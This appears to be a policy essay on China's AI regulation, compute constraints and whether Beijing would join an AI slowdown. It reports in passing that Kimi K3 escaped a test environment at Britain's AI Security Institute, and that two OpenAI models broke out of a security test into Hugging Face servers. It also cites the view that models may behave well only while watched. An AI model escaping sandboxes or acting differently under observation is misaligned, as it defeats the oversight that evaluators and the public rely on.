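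Loss of control gets less coverage in documents closer to binding law. Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China* reported that China's first national standards on AI security dealt with current harms and left out emerging frontier risks. A later issue found that the revised Cybersecurity Law created no new binding obligations for AI developers. The newsletter also reported that a major state-affiliated think tank accepted that advanced AI could escape control but ranked the problem a medium-to-low priority because it thought such an escape unlikely in the near term.

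Officials did more in 2026, mostly about agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. In May the CAC and other bodies issued guidelines telling developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behavior by agents. Under the guidelines, users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions. The Straits Times mentions no penalty for ignoring the guidelines. A standards body also published a 90-page report that covers 11 threats from agents and proposes eight new standards, according to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*.

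*China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reported in July that the authorities had begun building a benchmark to evaluate AI models. The benchmark addresses concerns including data leaks and false answers, which are real problems but very different from a model escaping control.

This preparation is serious and had moved beyond general statements by late 2026. It is harder to tell how far the leadership shares the drafters' concerns. A speaker in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* judged in May that the government had put AI safety up for discussion but had not settled its position. Xi Jinping spoke publicly about keeping AI under human control in July, but one view in DigiChina's *Forum* is that his remarks don't clearly show concern about alignment, the problem of making AI pursue the goals its developers intend.

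### Whether China has stopped a model for what it can do

There appears to be no documented case of a Chinese rule stopping or delaying a model because of its capabilities rather than its content. Looking for such a case is a good way to test all these readings.

Chinese authorities have blocked AI products. By February 2023 they had told Tencent and Ant Group not to offer ChatGPT on their platforms. That summer, Apple removed more than a hundred chatbot apps from its Chinese store on official orders, shortly before the Interim Measures took effect. Zhang cites both episodes, and neither involved a finding that a model was too capable. The months some companies spent waiting to launch aren't evidence that the rules restrain AI either, unless regulators were worried about something other than the chatbots' answers, and no evidence suggests that they were.

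Chinese companies have themselves held back some capabilities. Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, reports that Moonshot reduced the hacking abilities of its Kimi K3.1 Pro model, and that Zhipu ran security reviews before releasing GLM 5.3 in stages. DeepSeek paid an outside evaluator to assess whether its V4 Pro system could escape human control. Thorbecke mentions no government order behind any of these decisions. Officials may have applied pressure in private, and the companies had other reasons too, including the debate abroad about AI risk.

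In August 2026, Kimi K3, an earlier Moonshot model, got around the restrictions of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models. This gave Chinese regulators an obvious reason to act. The Straits Times reported the incident in an article on China's preparations for losing control of AI, but described no Chinese action against the model.

The lack of cases is weak evidence about what the Party would do in an emergency but better evidence about the present rules, because a regulator who follows the test for chatbots has little reason to reject a model for its capabilities. New export controls on AI, which Concordia AI covered in October 2026, could give officials another way to restrict models. Concordia described them in its headline as "not the end of open weight," meaning that Chinese companies could still publish models for anyone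 to download.

A regulator may also have stopped a dangerous model without anyone outside knowing. The algorithm registry publishes only successful filings, in limited form, so a rejected model would not appear there.

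## Whether strict rules mean China would slow down

Tegmark's reply to the "But China" objection works only if China's rules hold back the country's most capable models, or its government would hold them back if America did the same. Strict rules don't guarantee slow progress, because a company can spend months getting a chatbot approved while its researchers train the next model. Slow progress also wouldn't prove that Beijing is willing to stop, because a shortage of chips slows a laboratory even if its government wants faster progress and is trying to end the shortage.

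China could also slow down without strict rules. Chinese law currently sets no cap on frontier AI training, but the authorities halted Ant Group's share offering almost overnight in 2020, and they could probably halt a training run as quickly if it frightened them.

### How China caught up under its own rules

In June 2026, Sheehan cited China's record to rebut Americans who say that regulation would make the United States lose the AI race. When the Interim Measures took effect in 2023, China's best models were far behind America's, and the gap looked likely to grow. Instead it shrank, and by early 2025 DeepSeek had alarmed Silicon Valley and wiped hundreds of billions of dollars off American technology stocks. China largely caught up during four years under the world's most burdensome AI rules.

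Sheehan does not say the rules caused this. The rules delayed early launches, and some companies gave up on generative AI and turned to industrial uses. He thinks research talent, capital and computing power matter far more than policy, and China produces more top AI researchers than any other country. He also credits China's way of regulating, which is to issue narrow rules quickly and leave the details to technical standards that companies help shape. In 2022 Chinese regulators had only a crude understanding of algorithms, but years of meetings with companies taught them enough to enforce the rules more sensibly.

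China's progress under these rules is good evidence against the slogan that regulation loses the race, but it also weakens Tegmark's argument. If Chinese laboratories nearly closed the gap with the rules in force, the rules can't have held them back much. Someone who wants a slowdown can cite China's progress to show that a country can regulate AI and still compete, or cite China's rules to show that it restrains its frontier laboratories, but can't easily do both.

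The rules may have slowed China, since nobody knows how fast it would have moved without them. They also apply mostly at launch, so four years of experience with them cannot show what a limit on training would do.

Observers disagree about how far China has caught up. A Chinese commentator, 周 (2026), noted in *从技术变革到全球治理，人工智能的发展态势与秩序构建* that Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, came fourth among 189 models in a ranking by the testing company Artificial Analysis. It was ahead of Claude Opus 4.8, from the American developer Anthropic. Tang Jie of Zhipu was less optimistic, saying at an industry summit that the gap with American models "may not have narrowed," according to Geopolitechs' *A Coversation between China's Big Four in Foundation Models*. Sheehan thinks that America regained some ground in the year to June 2026, and cites the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model. Rankings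 also leave out models that laboratories keep in-house, because outsiders can't test them.

The gap in computing power is much wider. In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (Astral Codex Ten, 2025), the blogger Scott Alexander estimated that America had about ten times as much computing power as China, which he equated to a lead of one to two years. *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么* (2026), an article in the Party periodical 红旗文稿, lists foreign control of high-end training chips first among China's technical bottlenecks.

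So Chinese laboratories are slowed mostly by a lack of chips, which Beijing did not choose. It is less clear how they stay close to American laboratories despite the shortage. Alexander says they trained their best-known models on American chips stockpiled before the export controls or smuggled in afterwards. He adds that either country's technical advances soon spread to the other or get stolen. Chinese companies also publish their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so rivals can study and build on each other's work. The essay in 红旗文稿 concedes that China has long been better at improving existing approaches than at inventing new ones.

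If that is right, an American slowdown would slow China somewhat even if Beijing did nothing, because Chinese laboratories would have less to learn from. The effect would be limited, since they could keep advancing until they caught up with American laboratories, and only then would they have to make advances on their own. But this is a better reason to expect China to slow down than anything in the Interim Measures.

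### What restraint would cost America

Alexander estimated computing power as part of working out what safety rules would cost. He looked at California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a similar federal proposal by Dean Ball. He estimated that METR and Apollo Research, two nonprofits that already test models for dangerous abilities, spend roughly $5 million and $15 million a year. He allowed $25 million for a large company to do the same work, which is at most 0.1% of the $25 billion or more needed to train a model like GPT-6.

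People at AI laboratories told Alexander that staff time, complexity and delay would cost more than the tests, and suggested a figure of 1 percent of training costs. He added perhaps another 1 percent for the next round of demands, such as outside audits and chips that report their location. With 2 percent added to the cost, a model that would have been 10 times the size of China's best would be about 9.8 times its size (10 divided by 1.02).

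He compares this with the effect of chip exports. He cites forecasts from the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that America would add 31 times as much computing power as China in 2026 if nobody smuggled chips, and 10 times as much if smuggling continued. If America allowed sales of advanced chips to China, it would add about twice as much. He argues that anyone worried about losing to China should worry far more about those sales than about safety tests.

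Rohit Krishnan agreed with most of these points but not with the conclusion. In Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, he argued that the direct cost of compliance understates how much rules slow a company. Facebook's legal department has about 2,000 of the company's 80,000 employees, or 2.5 percent, but he thinks it slows the business by far more than that. Safety rules could likewise slow each round of experiments, deter talented young researchers and grow stricter over time, as financial rules did after 2008.

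Krishnan is right that a payroll share is a poor measure of delay, but he doesn't measure the delay either. Chinese companies faced much heavier requirements than the ones whose cost Alexander estimated. They lost time and abandoned projects, the kind of friction Krishnan describes, and still caught up. This evidence isn't decisive, since a follower can copy the leader's choices and may lose less from a slow process, but it does suggest that American companies could comply with the light American laws and still compete.

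A pause by America alone would shorten its lead far more than a 2 percent cost would. If a tenfold advantage is worth one to two years and computing power grows steadily, a 2 percent cost would take three to six days off the lead. A six-month pause would use up between a quarter and half of it, and a two-year pause would use up all of it. American companies would still have their chips afterward, so they might recover quickly, but the 9.8 figure can't be used to defend a pause. Alexander doesn't use it that way, and he says that most people who discuss a pause want one that binds both countries.

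Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, took a position between the two in September 2026. In his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier," he urged the industry to slow down but warned that America's lead over "authoritarian regimes, chiefly the Chinese Communist Party" would limit how far it could. On this view, America can give up some of its lead but should not fall behind while China continues. He therefore wanted to protect the lead, and *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that he asked Washington to stop selling China powerful chips and the equipment to make them, and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese use of data centers abroad. He also wanted action against distillation, which is training one model on another's output.

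A few days later, House Speaker Mike Johnson made the usual American argument that a moratorium would make the country lose its edge over China and that AI companies can regulate themselves. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in Global Times, quoted Chinese experts who said that Americans who wanted to slow down and those who did not were both trying to contain China.

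Global Times has an obvious interest in saying so, but Amodei's plan does have a problem, because China would have to accept a lasting disadvantage in chips and then cooperate with the country that imposed it. Amodei could answer that America has no room to slow down without a lead, which is true if Alexander's figures are right. But the export controls that would make it safer for America to slow down may also make China less likely to do so.

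### Whether Beijing would hold back

The writer Derek Thompson says in *How China Thinks About AI* (2026) that the "But China" objection depends on a prediction about Beijing, yet many people who use it to defend American strategy admit they are not experts on China.

How sure one needs to be of Chinese restraint depends on how dangerous one thinks superintelligence is. A hawk might value a safe American superintelligence at 100, a safe Chinese one at 25, a world without any at 90, and a disaster at 0. If America would win a race and the winner has a 20 percent chance of losing control, racing is worth 80. Holding back is worth 90 if China abstains and 20 if it doesn't, so the hawk should hold back only if at least 86 percent sure that China will abstain. At the 90 percent risk that Tegmark gave in his debate with Ball, racing is worth only 10, and a 9 percent chance of Chinese abstention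 is enough. The values are made up, but they show how the same evidence about China could be enough for Tegmark but not for a hawk.

The control argument assumes that China's leaders see superintelligence as a threat to their power. Until recently, little in the Party's own publications suggested that they did, but on November 16, 2026, its theory journal Qiushi printed an article that comes close to suggesting it. In *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战*, 青 (2026) wrote that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints, and warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals that conflict with human expectations and might even threaten human survival.

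According to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. The post cautions that some Chinese readers interpret the phrase for "intelligence explosion" more loosely, and that the article may express the journal's view rather than a change of policy. The article calls for red lines, human control of AI and room for industry to experiment, but not for a slowdown. It suggests that countries begin cooperating on less sensitive subjects such as climate warnings and disaster relief, which have little to do with frontier training.

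Qiushi's website published a blunter essay in July, after two OpenAI models broke out of a security test and into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* (钟, 2026) treated loss of control as a real risk but insisted that refusing to develop AI was not the answer. It criticized America for neglecting safety and Europe for regulating so strictly that it hurt innovation. This is some evidence against the claim that China is stricter than the West, since a Party website presents Europe's strictness as a mistake to avoid.

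On September 14, ten days before Trump and Xi were due to meet, China's foreign ministry dismissed the American debate as "fear-mongering." Trump wrote that the only guardrail America needed was a strong and smart president, according to *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026). But by September 26 the two governments had agreed to set up a formal dialogue on AI, according to *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026).

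The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Trump said the next day that they had agreed to "some joint guardrails," and Bessent said that humans would stay involved in military decisions. China's short published record of the meeting adds little. Keeping people in charge of weapons is worthwhile, but it would not stop either country from training a more powerful model.

Opinion in China is also less hostile to a slowdown than the foreign ministry sounded. *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2026) found that official attacks on Amodei's essay were mainly about its claims about China and hardly addressed the idea of slowing down. Many people in Chinese technology and policy circles doubted Amodei's motives or thought the plan impractical, but that is different from rejecting it. A few influential ones privately expressed interest in slowing down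 as a response to frontier risks. This makes a mutual agreement more plausible, but it doesn't support Tegmark's stronger 2024 claim that China would hold back even if America didn't exist.

Chinese laboratories are working toward the kind of system that the Party would forbid if the control argument were right. Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training," and Tencent's chief AI scientist has called recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, "a very plain idea." Both spoke openly, which suggests that they did not expect the government to object. Their statements appear in the post by jacquesthibs, whose impression is that Chinese companies believe in AGI but not yet in superintelligence.

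The Chinese government is supporting the country's AI developers. In May 2026 China's state semiconductor fund was negotiating to lead a $45 billion financing round for DeepSeek, according to ETO's *Chinese AI undercuts American models* (2026). It would be the fund's first public investment in a Chinese developer of large language models. The current Five-Year Plan names AGI as a goal separate from large models, according to ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*. Observers could once read the Chinese term as "general-purpose AI," but the plan's wording now makes that difficult.

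A government that fears losing power to AI might still do all this if it thinks the danger is far off. ChinaTalk reports that Chinese scientists increasingly see self-improvement as a route to AGI but do not expect the rapid, software-driven explosion that many in Silicon Valley expect. The essay in 红旗文稿 goes further and describes AI as a tool of production, with no mind or will of its own. Leaders who believe that have no reason to stop a laboratory from improving AI.

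They may also believe that they can control it. 范 (2026), a researcher at an industry ministry center, accepts in *我们需要什么样的通用人工智能* that models may behave well only while someone is watching and that safeguards added afterwards can fail. This is close to what Western safety researchers say. But 范 concludes that China needs an AGI it can govern, with safety built in from the start, and treats calls for a pause as a distraction from the question of what kind of AGI China needs.

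Alexander thought in 2025 that China's leaders didn't really believe in superintelligence and so seemed content to stay a year or two behind. Krishnan replied that this could change quickly, and that the Party is very good at moving money toward whatever it decides is strategic. Tegmark also expects the leaders to change their minds, but thinks they would then shut the work down. Whether Krishnan or Tegmark is right depends on whether the leaders also conclude that nobody can control a superintelligence.

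光明网's *如何给智能体划边界？* (2026) reports that Fang Binxing of the Chinese Academy of Engineering proposed at a conference on November 20 that an AI be allowed to improve itself but not to approve its own evolution. A laboratory could follow that rule and still race toward superintelligence, as long as a person approved each step.
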